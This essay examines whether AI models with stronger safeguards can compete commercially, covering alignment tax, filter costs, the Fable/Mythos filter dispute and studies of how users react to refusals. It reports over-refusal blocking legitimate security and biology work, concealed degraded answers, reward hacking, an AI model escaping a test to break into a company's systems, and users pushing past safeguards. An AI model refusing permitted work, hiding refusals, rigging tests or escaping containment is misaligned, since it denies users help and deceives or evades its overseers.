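# Can AI Models with Stronger Safeguards Survive Market Competition?

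## What counts as a constrained model, and what counts as survival

AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are commercial products, and the companies that sell them limit what they will do. A company trains its model to refuse some requests, filters what users type and what the model returns, sometimes checks who a customer is, and tests each new version before release, which can delay the release. Any such measure that limits harm from a model is a safeguard. Safeguards cost money, take time, and occasionally frustrate a customer who wanted an answer and got a refusal. If a rival has weaker safeguards, that customer can switch to it. Well-informed people disagree about whether a model with stronger safeguards can keep its place in the market against such rivals.

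Many of them expect the careful firm to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, warns that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected market forces to push firms into releasing models that they privately think are likely to do outsized harm. Others expect customers to reward trustworthy products. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (2025), "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'" Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that a developer which competes well while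 being careful can start a "race to the top", in which its rivals have to become careful too.

Dario Amodei has made statements that support both the optimists and the pessimists. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that in December 2025 he described "synergies" between safety research and sales, because "businesses value trust and reliability". *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers an interview two months later in which he complained of incredible commercial pressure, which he said Anthropic makes "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". These statements can both be true, because "safety" covers measures that differ greatly in who benefits from them, and they probably don't all sell equally well.

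### A matter of degree

No leading developer sells a model without safeguards, so products cannot be divided simply into safe and unsafe. Anthropic uses several layers of safeguards, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told Kahn. The company removes some material, such as papers on potentially dangerous viruses, from its training data. Separate AI models screen users' questions and check Claude's answers. One team attacks the system to find its weak points, and another investigates suspicious users. Competitors take similar measures. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and that several added safeguards to new releases that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

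A constrained model is one sold with more or stricter safeguards than its rivals, and a less constrained model is a rival with fewer or weaker ones. The same model can be strict compared with one competitor and lax compared with another, or strict about viruses and relaxed about medical advice. Some open-weight models are the least constrained, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. A user with some skill can train the refusals out of such a model, and the original developer can't restore them in that copy.

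Strictness is also a poor measure of protection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), give the example of a fraudster who uses a model to write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords. Each request looks innocent by itself, and nothing in it shows whether the sender works in marketing or in crime, so the model must either refuse both or help both. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong elsewhere, such as in email filters and browser protections. Their argument seems strongest for ordinary tasks like this one, and weaker where the request reveals its purpose. Still, it means a developer can bear the full commercial loss from a refusal and gain very little safety. They also grant that training models to behave well was instrumental in making them fit to sell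 at all, which supports the optimistic view that models with safeguards can compete.

### Who gains and who pays

Some safeguards protect the buyer. A bank that puts an AI assistant on its website, for example, needs it to quote the right fees and never reveal one customer's balance to another. When the assistant makes such mistakes, customers complain to the bank or close their accounts, so the bank has good reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer, and it can run trials before it signs a contract. Some buyers do seem to choose this way. Nick Johnston, who leads a partnerships team at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, said customers want to know whether the model does what they ask. Safety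 in this sense is hard to distinguish from ordinary quality, which companies have always been able to charge for.

Other safeguards protect third parties. If a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image generator for a nude version, a refusal gives him, the customer, less than he asked for. The colleague benefits, though she has paid nothing and may never hear of it. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality. Bengio and colleagues use fake intimate images as an example, since the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the product's development costs.

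Buyers do pay a little to protect strangers. A firm that licenses an image generator for its marketing department, for example, would rather not see its supplier in the news. How much the supplier gains from protecting strangers depends heavily on whether anyone can trace the harm back to it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. After a vehicle accident, it is fairly easy to connect the injury with the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still argue about what harm social media causes, and the companies have arguably invested too little in safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Much of the harm to third parties seems closer to the social media case, since a fraud victim who receives a well-written email can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any did.

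Some customers also want a safeguard removed. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has since warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or give up purchases. Daniela Amodei's remark that nobody asks for a less safe product is true of the bank, but not of the man with the photograph or a government that wants no limits beyond the law. Her analogy in the WIRED article was a car company that publishes its crash tests, which measure how well a car protects its buyer.

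Safeguards that protect society at large are the hardest to sell. Suppose a bookkeeper is waiting for a new model that will reconcile her clients' accounts faster, and the developer holds it back for six weeks to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In return, she gets a very small reduction in a risk she shares with all of humanity, and she would get the same reduction if she bought from a competitor. Nobody can show her afterwards that the delay prevented anything. She has no selfish reason to pay for this safeguard, and if a rival's model is available now, she has some reason to switch.

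For the largest harms, the developer's own incentive to take care weakens as well. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster that costs a thousand times its value hurts it no more than one that just bankrupts it. Insurance could in principle close part of that gap, but Anthropic told investors, in a passage Nolan quotes, that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for the most advanced AI companies, describes a further distortion. Young firms race for dominance while fighting to stay solvent, and together these pressures lead them to take even less care over rare, extreme risks than the race alone would.

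Suppose a safeguard costs *c* per customer and is worth *b* to that customer and *e* to everybody else. The developer can recover the cost through its price only if *b* is greater than *c*, but society as a whole gains whenever *b* + *e* is greater than *c*. When *b* < *c* < *b* + *e*, the safeguard is worth having but no customer will pay for it, which economists call a market failure. For example, the bank would pay for a hypothetical safeguard that costs $2 and saves it $5, but no buyer would pay $2 for one that saves them 50 cents and saves strangers $20, although it is much more valuable overall. The benefit to others hardly matters for the bank's assistant, but it is nearly all of the benefit of the bookkeeper's six-week wait.

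Real safeguards do not always fit neatly into these categories. A filter that stops outsiders from manipulating a model may both protect a company's secrets and stop the model from explaining how to make a weapon. Kahn lists both benefits, along with the avoidance of hate speech, when he explains why business customers like Claude. This overlap is probably the optimists' strongest argument. When the same safeguard serves both the bank and the public, the bank's money also pays for the public's protection, and *b* alone may cover the cost. The overlap ends when a developer delays a release, which gives the waiting customer little beyond a better-tested product, or when a model refuses to do something the customer wants.

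The reasoning behind the more pessimistic half of this argument is old and widely accepted, but there are few direct measurements from the AI market. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, traces underinvestment in AI safety to the same two causes, pressure to outpace rivals and harms that fall on other people. He contrasts this with civil engineering, where nobody commissions a "safe bridge" because safety is part of what a bridge is. Bengio and colleagues write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may" face a competitive disadvantage, but the works they cite are largely theory and analogy: a textbook on environmental policy, a review of tobacco regulation, and several mathematical models of AI races. They also find only limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run. The theory gives good grounds to expect that buyers will underpay for some safeguards,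 but it doesn't establish by how much, and the shortfall might be too small for a developer to notice.

### What it would mean to survive

The least demanding sense of survival is that the developer stays in business. Dario Amodei used this sense when he said that if Anthropic sits on the sidelines while others release new models, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez). Anthropic is doing well by this standard. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before its planned stock market listing, puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its money in hand at $131 billion. We can learn little from these figures about why customers chose Anthropic. Kahn attributes much of Claude's success to how well it writes code, and a careful company with an excellent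 product may prosper in spite of its safeguards.

A company can also survive by dropping the safeguards that made it different, but then the constrained model has not survived. This could realistically happen, because the pressure to stay in business affects what a developer will give up. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using its models to build better ones. Using models this way is among the developments that people worried about AI would most like to slow down.

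Holding a large market share is a stricter test of survival, and the result depends on the market. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated from survey data that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google about 20. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the numbers. OpenAI was far ahead among the general public, where Kahn gives it 800 million weekly users and Claude some tens of millions. A constrained model can therefore lead among companies that value reliability while trailing far behind among consumers.

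Market share matters less for some safeguards than for others. If a constrained model wins 95% of customers, they benefit fully from its reliability. But the woman in the photograph is hardly safer, because the man who wants the picture will look for a less constrained product and needs only one. For protecting third parties and society, the behavior of the least constrained widely available model can matter more than which model leads the market.

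The most ambitious sense of survival is becoming the default, the product that others copy or build on. A small number of models already underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a fault in one of them can spread to every application that depends on it. A safeguard can spread the same way. Daniela Amodei had something like this in mind when she told WIRED that Anthropic was setting "minimum safety standards just by what we’re putting into the economy". A constrained model could survive in this sense even if its developer failed, provided every rival had adopted its safeguards.

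Besides quality and price, network effects, switching costs and lock-in can help determine which product becomes the default. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, as with the telephone. A switching cost is the money, time or data a customer loses by moving to another supplier. For AI models, it can include the loss of familiarity. After users protested that a new version of ChatGPT had lost the "personality" of the old one, Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, called such changes "a whole new switching cost". Lock-in occurs when customers stay with a product although they would choose a different one if they were starting afresh. All three can keep customers with an established model, whether it is more or less constrained.

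## What safeguards cost, and how design lowers the cost

A safeguard that mostly protects people other than the customer is hard to sell, but the developer hardly needs to sell it if it adds almost no expense or delay and barely weakens the model. The survival of models with stronger safeguards therefore depends a good deal on how far developers can reduce the "alignment tax", researchers' term for the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. This includes ability that the model loses in safety training and computing power that filters use. Safeguards also inconvenience customers when a filter blocks a legitimate request, when they have to prove who they are, or when they wait for a model that the developer is still holding back.

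The computing cost has been fairly easy to cut. Wrongly blocked requests have caused far more trouble, especially for people working in computer security and biology.

### Ability lost in training

The best evidence of lost ability comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained such models in two stages. The first taught a model to reason, which made it better at solving problems but less safe. The second made it safe again but reduced its reasoning ability, a loss they named the safety tax. They used two sets of safety examples, and according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the set that improved safety more also caused a larger loss of general ability.

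*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid the tax, defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. The tax is zero if performance stays the same or improves. If a model's score fell from 80 points to 76, for example, the tax would be 4 points.

Safety training can do this damage because it alters parameters that the model also uses to reason. One remedy is to freeze the parameters most important for reasoning and train the rest. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists this remedy and several others, such as taking the safety examples from an existing reasoning model or using examples with shorter chains of reasoning. The method in *SAVeR$^2$* picks examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results that a program can check. These methods help, but the 2025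 survey found that the ones it covered still left a slight loss.

The experiments are probably closer to a bad case than to a typical commercial model, because they add safety training as a separate last step, whereas a developer can mix in other material that keeps the model useful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, goes further and assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful. In Tsoy's economic model, a company first chooses the balance between safety and usefulness that suits it commercially, and more data only helps it hit that balance more precisely. This is an assumption, though, and Tsoy applies it only to everyday failures such as toxic language or unqualified advice, not to catastrophic risks.

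Some safety training also makes the product better. For example, safety researchers worry about reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task to get credit for finishing it. If a model rigs a test instead of fixing the code, the programmer is left with code that still doesn't work. Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its September 2026 model cheated less in training than its predecessor and ignored explicit constraints less often, and the same model scored higher at coding and office work. Anthropic changed many things between the two versions, so we can't credit the safety training with the higher scores, but safety and performance evidently can improve together.

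### Filters and false alarms

Other safeguards leave the main model unchanged and add a classifier, a smaller AI model that looks for harmful requests or answers and blocks them. Anthropic's first such system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for what the user typed and another for what the model wrote. When the researchers ran it on 5,000 randomly selected conversations from Claude's users, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, which is considerably expensive for a service with tens of millions of users.

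The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), checks each request together with its answer in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple calculation on internal signals that the main model already produces as it writes, so it adds very little computation. The second is a heavier check. The researchers tested four designs on real traffic and against people hired to attack them. The two-stage design was the most robust and used computing most efficiently, and the researchers judged its refusal rate in the first week of real use acceptable.

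*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a similar way to save computing. After Claude answers, the system asks it whether the conversation looked harmful. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the check needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. It caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations.

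A false-alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for a filter that blocks people. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse. Out of a million conversations, a check with these rates would catch 78 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Cutting off 10,000 customers to stop 78 offenders would be absurd, but looking more closely at the flagged conversations can be sensible. Anthropic uses the method to supplement its other classifiers for finding misuse.

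Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. It is a bigger problem for customers who use agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves in many steps. If a filter wrongly blocks each step with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one block in $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of steps therefore has a 63% chance of blocking a 200-step task at least once. At 0.05%, the chance is about 10%. A company that runs agents overnight would certainly notice the difference between these two filters, while someone who asks a chatbot five questions a day barely would.

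Real blocks are not independent. An agent that repairs a firewall may set off the same filter repeatedly, while one that reconciles invoices never does. The filter then interrupts fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but it makes some kinds of work nearly impossible. An average over all customers is therefore a poor guide to any one customer's experience.

### The dispute over Claude Fable

Anthropic's Fable models made this problem public. On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter flagged a request, the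 older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin", and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. It blocked prohibited work, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It allowed some low-risk work and blocked a large fraction of the rest of that work as part of the margin. Debugging and repairing known flaws counted as benign, so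 any blocks there were mistakes.

The biology filters were broader still. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. An average below 5% could therefore include a copywriter who used Fable for weeks without seeing a notice and a virologist who got the weaker model nearly every time.

Security specialists complained at once. The French technology site Developpez.com reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* that simple code analysis set off the filters, which seemed to researchers to react to keywords. David Bianco of the security firm Cisco Talos called the problem a "safety penalty". An analyst whose model refuses to help during an attack has to do the work by hand, while the attacker can use a model that doesn't refuse. In *The safety penalty*,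 Bianco (2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the company's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual commercial model refused the forensic work, and its staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

Bianco's employer sells security services, and he doesn't say which commercial model refused, so the case is not evidence against Fable in particular. It does show that a refusal can harm the people a cybersecurity safeguard should help. The developer who writes the blog ./techtipsy describes a smaller problem of the same kind in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude found a security flaw in his own product that took one line to fix, and then a filter stopped the work. Anthropic lists fixing a flaw like this as benign. But he also wanted to know whether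 published attack code would work against his service, which can be part of an ordinary repair but is much closer to what the filters are supposed to stop.

The restrictions briefly became more disruptive before they became less so. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1 with a new filter that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic conceded that the filter also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding. The company had found that several weaker models could spot the same software flaws. If so, the stricter filter inconvenienced programmers for very little extra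 protection, though it did get the product back on the market.

Anthropic then relaxed the filters in steps. In August it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, mostly by letting through questions about health and schoolwork. In September, with Fable 5.1, it let the model look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them, and it expected users of its coding product to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Together, the two 60% cuts would leave about 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks, although Anthropic didn't measure them in quite the same way.

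Because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, comparing them gives a rare estimate of how much filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. The gap was similar in June on Program Bench, another coding test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Mythos 5 a score of 84 to 93% and Opus 4.8 a score of 79 to 88%, and notes that Fable's filters blocked the tasks. A developer that leads by 18 points can easily absorb a loss of about five, but the same loss could put a developer behind a rival whose model was otherwise equally good.

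### Identity checks, waiting and delay

Anthropic's answer to the defenders was to verify them. It already ran a Cyber Verification Program for its less capable models, and in October 2026 it extended the programme to Mythos and divided it into three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
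| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing attack code | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

An individual applicant has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, stores on Anthropic's behalf. Organisations need business records and security controls, and the two higher levels also require background checks. Unless a customer has an exemption, Anthropic keeps data from the work to watch for misuse. The blogger objected to the wait, the passport and the stored data, and used an open-weight model hosted in the European Union instead.

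His complaint makes sense because verification takes mostly the same effort however much work the applicant plans to do. A bank with 40 security staff applies once and spreads that effort over years of work, but a lone developer with a one-line repair spends more time on the application than on the repair. Waiting times have improved since earlier in October, when Anthropic aimed to decide within seven business days. It now aims for two days for the lowest level. Some businesses can't yet get approval whatever they submit, including any company that wants to sell a security product in which its own customers write instructions to the model.

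Not having identity checks can also be expensive. If Anthropic had been able to tell in June which users were American, it could have kept serving them during the export controls.

A delayed release affects every customer, including those who would never have set off a filter. A developer may need extra weeks to test a model and build safeguards for it. Meanwhile the model earns little, which can be very expensive if a rival releases first. Anthropic showed a model of this class to a limited group in April 2026 and released one to the public in June, after what it described as months of work on the safeguards. In the last month of that work, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people on the problem. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable by "weeks or months". It used broad filters instead, which let other customers have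 the model sooner but blocked some of biologists' legitimate work.

### Designs that cost less

A developer can reduce false alarms by making a filter less sensitive, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training it to tell similar requests apart more accurately, which need not. Anthropic's August change mainly improved accuracy. The company rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology with the help of outside experts and trained the classifier on new examples. Its decision to permit searches for software flaws, by contrast, allowed more requests through, and the company accepts that attackers sometimes benefit from such searches. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic considers the filters of Fable 5.2 as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but this is the developer's own judgement, and a smaller safety margin leaves less room for error.

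Anthropic also considers whether a capability is already available elsewhere. It wants to stop Fable from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, but if many models can find a flaw, it would rather let Fable find and fix it. The restrictions are therefore strictest where Fable is ahead of its competitors, and they can loosen as the others catch up. This helps Anthropic commercially, because customers lose least where they could most easily switch. But it gives up some protection, because a common capability can still be dangerous. If every developer reasons this way, the least careful one ends up setting the limits for all of them.

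Verified access addresses a problem that filters can't solve alone. As with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, a request to test a company's defences may look the same whether it comes from an employee or an attacker. Checking who is asking, and with whose permission, helps the provider tell them apart. It can then give a hospital's security team looser filters while keeping strict ones for most users. But a verified person can still misuse the model, and a thief can steal a verified account, so the programme requires secure logins and forbids some uses, such as extortion, at every level.

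Passing a blocked request to a weaker model can make a false alarm less disruptive. In the 200-step example, a refusal might stop the whole job, but with a fallback the agent may finish it with one step done less well. This doesn't always work. In OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate a computer, Anthropic gave a task a score of zero when Fable's filters intervened. Opus 4.8 is also a capable model, so a person with bad intentions still gets whatever help it provides.

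It also matters whether users are told about the switch. Fable 5 originally had another restriction, on requests for help with building advanced AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reason, a concern about speeding up other developers who might lack matching safeguards. Under this restriction, the model gave worse answers without notifying the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported, and critics objected that customers should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't. The critics had a point, because a hidden restriction gives customers a reason to doubt every disappointing answer, while a visible fallback limits their distrust to the answers that carry a notice. The notice does give up some protection, since it also lets would-be attackers know that their request was flagged.

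Developers can replace some blocking with monitoring. A check after the answer, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, doesn't interrupt anybody, but it can't stop the first harmful answer. It also requires the developer to keep records, and Anthropic's rule that it would store all Fable traffic for 30 days was unpopular with companies that have secrets to protect. In September, Anthropic announced a system in which business customers keep the records on their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. This solves most of the privacy problem, but it means a dishonest customer would usually be the one investigating its own misuse.

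The last option is to build a safeguard into something that rival products share. In Tsoy's model, one AI developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer's safety training benefits all of them, so accepting it puts no agency at a disadvantage to another. The developer may still spend too little on safety, because it receives only part of the benefit. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a safeguard bypass is. If governments and companies adopted it, a minor failure might no longer take a product off the market for weeks, and all the developers would face similar expectations.

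A shared standard that several companies must agree on is likely to be weaker than the strictest of them would choose, and a mistake in a shared layer affects every product built on it. The layer also has to support the safeguard. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet allow human review of automated safety warnings, so Anthropic offers verified access there only to some customers. A model that runs on a company's own computers, as open-weight models can, may not use a shared layer at all.

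## How users respond when a model refuses

Better filters reduce wrong refusals, but some will remain, and a model that won't help with weapons will refuse some requests by design. Users who are refused might rephrase the request, ask about something else, or leave for a rival model. The evidence so far suggests that users strongly dislike refusals, but that fewer of them end the conversation than one would expect from their ratings.

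Simply comparing conversations in which a model refused with those in which it answered gives a misleading estimate of how many users leave because of a refusal. Models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make such requests tend to leave early anyway. Someone who types an obscenity to test the chatbot may leave after one message whatever it replies. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem, but the company would have to answer requests that it believes it should refuse. A business that builds its product on another firm's model can't run such an experiment, because it doesn't control when the model refuses.

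### A natural experiment in chat logs

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using the randomness in the models themselves. A model picks its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request another time. For example, the chatbot Vicuna-13b twice received an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The first time it refused and the user left, and the second time it answered and the user carried on. One pair proves nothing, but over many such pairs chance decides who gets the refusal, much as a coin toss does in a medical trial.

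Kireyev applied the idea to 15 models in two large collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. He kept only conversations whose first message an automated moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky, and recorded whether the model refused that message and whether the user then sent another. Near-identical prompts are fairly scarce, so his main estimate uses all of these conversations and adjusts statistically for what each prompt said and how risky it was. The quantity he estimated is

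$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1]$$

Here $T = 1$ means that the model refused. $Y(1)$ is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and $Y(0)$ is defined the same way for an answer. The effect $\tau$ is how much the refusal changed the user's chance of continuing, averaged over the conversations in which the model actually refused.

Kireyev tested four of the models on two sets of conversations each, which made 19 combinations, and 13 of them had enough data for a precise estimate. These are nine of the 13:

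| Model and conversations | Change in the chance of continuing (percentage points) | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, extra risky prompts | −2.9 | Yes |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | No |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 | No |
| Llama-13b, without safety training | +0.3 | No |
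| GPT-3.5-turbo, extra risky prompts | +8.2 | No |

Seven of the 13 estimates showed a clear drop in the share of users who continued after a refusal, of about 3 to 17 percentage points. If 60 out of 100 users would have continued after an answer, a 17-point drop would leave 43. The other six estimates showed no clear effect, but some of the true effects may not be small. For GPT-4o-mini on the riskier prompts, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of 11.5 points to a rise of 1.8.

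The raw comparison exaggerates several of these losses. Users of Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but once Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked for, the gap shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance. A company that looked only at the raw figures might overestimate how many users its safeguards drive away and loosen them for very little gain.

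Unusually, users of GPT-3.5-turbo seemed more likely to continue after a refusal. Kireyev examined their follow-ups and found that about 41% were blank messages, which made the model try again, and it often complied. Of the rest, 78% repeated the refused request or pushed it further. In a chat log, these users look like people who stayed, though they were trying to get past the safeguard.

The two GPT-4o figures come from the same version of the model but different groups of users, so the loss depends on the users as well as the model. This makes it risky to apply Kireyev's numbers elsewhere. The people in his logs were mostly enthusiasts and testers who wrote in English, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. The prompts could also differ in some way that his adjustment missed, but to overturn six of the 13 estimates, such a difference would have to more than triple the odds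 of a refusal.

Losses of this size are small when spread over all of a company's traffic. Anthropic's first classifiers added about 38 refusals per 10,000 conversations. Even if each refusal had made the conversation 17 percentage points more likely to end early, only six or seven of the 10,000 would have ended early as a result. But the losses would be concentrated among the few people who are refused repeatedly, such as the virologists and security specialists whom Fable's filters kept interrupting. Kireyev measured the effect of a refusal in the model's first reply, so the study doesn't show how users respond to a tenth refusal.

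### Votes between two answers

Users seem far less forgiving of a refusal when they can compare it with another model's reply. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 of these replies by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the replies in nearly 50,000 comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to today's gold price, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When an ethical refusal faced an ordinary answer, it won 4% of the time.

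The set-up probably explains much of the contrast with Kireyev's results. In the Arena, the rival's answer is already on the screen and takes no effort to choose. In an ordinary chat, a user who gets a refusal has to go elsewhere to find out whether another model would have helped, and many apparently don't bother. Most customers are somewhere in between. Some may have a second chatbot open in another tab, while others may work for an employer that pays for only one. If this explanation is right, a refusal hurts a developer more when its customers can easily switch.

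Pasch also found that voters penalized refusals less when the reason was obvious. He ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, and ethical refusals won 11% of votes when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. They won 15% for prompts about illegal activity. But 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts the tool had not flagged, including harmless jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so not all of these refusals were mistakes. Still, a developer that stopped refusing the jokes would please a lot of voters and lose almost no protection.

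A large lead in quality can outweigh users' dislike of refusals. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website, by then called LMArena, to build an economic model of how people choose between AI models. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but gave better answers, and they kept the larger market share. Their strictness still meant that weaker open-source models could compete for people with risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino estimated that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could remove this advantage and benefit the proprietary models. The market shares are estimated from votes, so they don't measure how many paying customers a strict developer loses.

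### How the model words its refusal

Developers can choose how their models refuse a request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 Americans a set of questions, each with an invented motive. For example, a participant asking how companies prevent network intrusions might play an IT specialist or a hacker. Participants then saw a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal and rated, among other things, how likely they were to keep using the chatbot, from 1 to 7.

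A full answer scored about 5.5. A flat refusal lowered the score by 3.0 points, and a refusal with an explanation or a suggested alternative lowered it by about 2.2. Partial compliance, Zheng and colleagues' term for a vague, general reply that never mentions withholding anything, lowered it by only 1.2. The motive hardly mattered, as people playing hackers liked getting an answer about as much as people playing specialists did.

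I would not want a developer to rely on partial compliance as the study defines it, even though it seems like an easy way to keep users, because the reply hides the refusal. Participants saw one reply to each question and had no chance to discover that it was deliberately vague. Critics of Fable's hidden restriction objected to this kind of concealment. Telling users about the refusal may not drive many more of them away. Pasch found that replies that stated an ethical concern and then attempted the task won 27% of votes against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. Such a reply gives the user some of what they asked for, so it only suits requests where part of the answer is harmless.

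When a model must refuse outright, a longer reply seems to help. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more votes. In Kireyev's logs, short refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 led to a loss of 16.6 points, compared with 9.6 for long ones. Refusals from many models still include little explanation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Among GPT-4o's refusals, 92% gave no reason.

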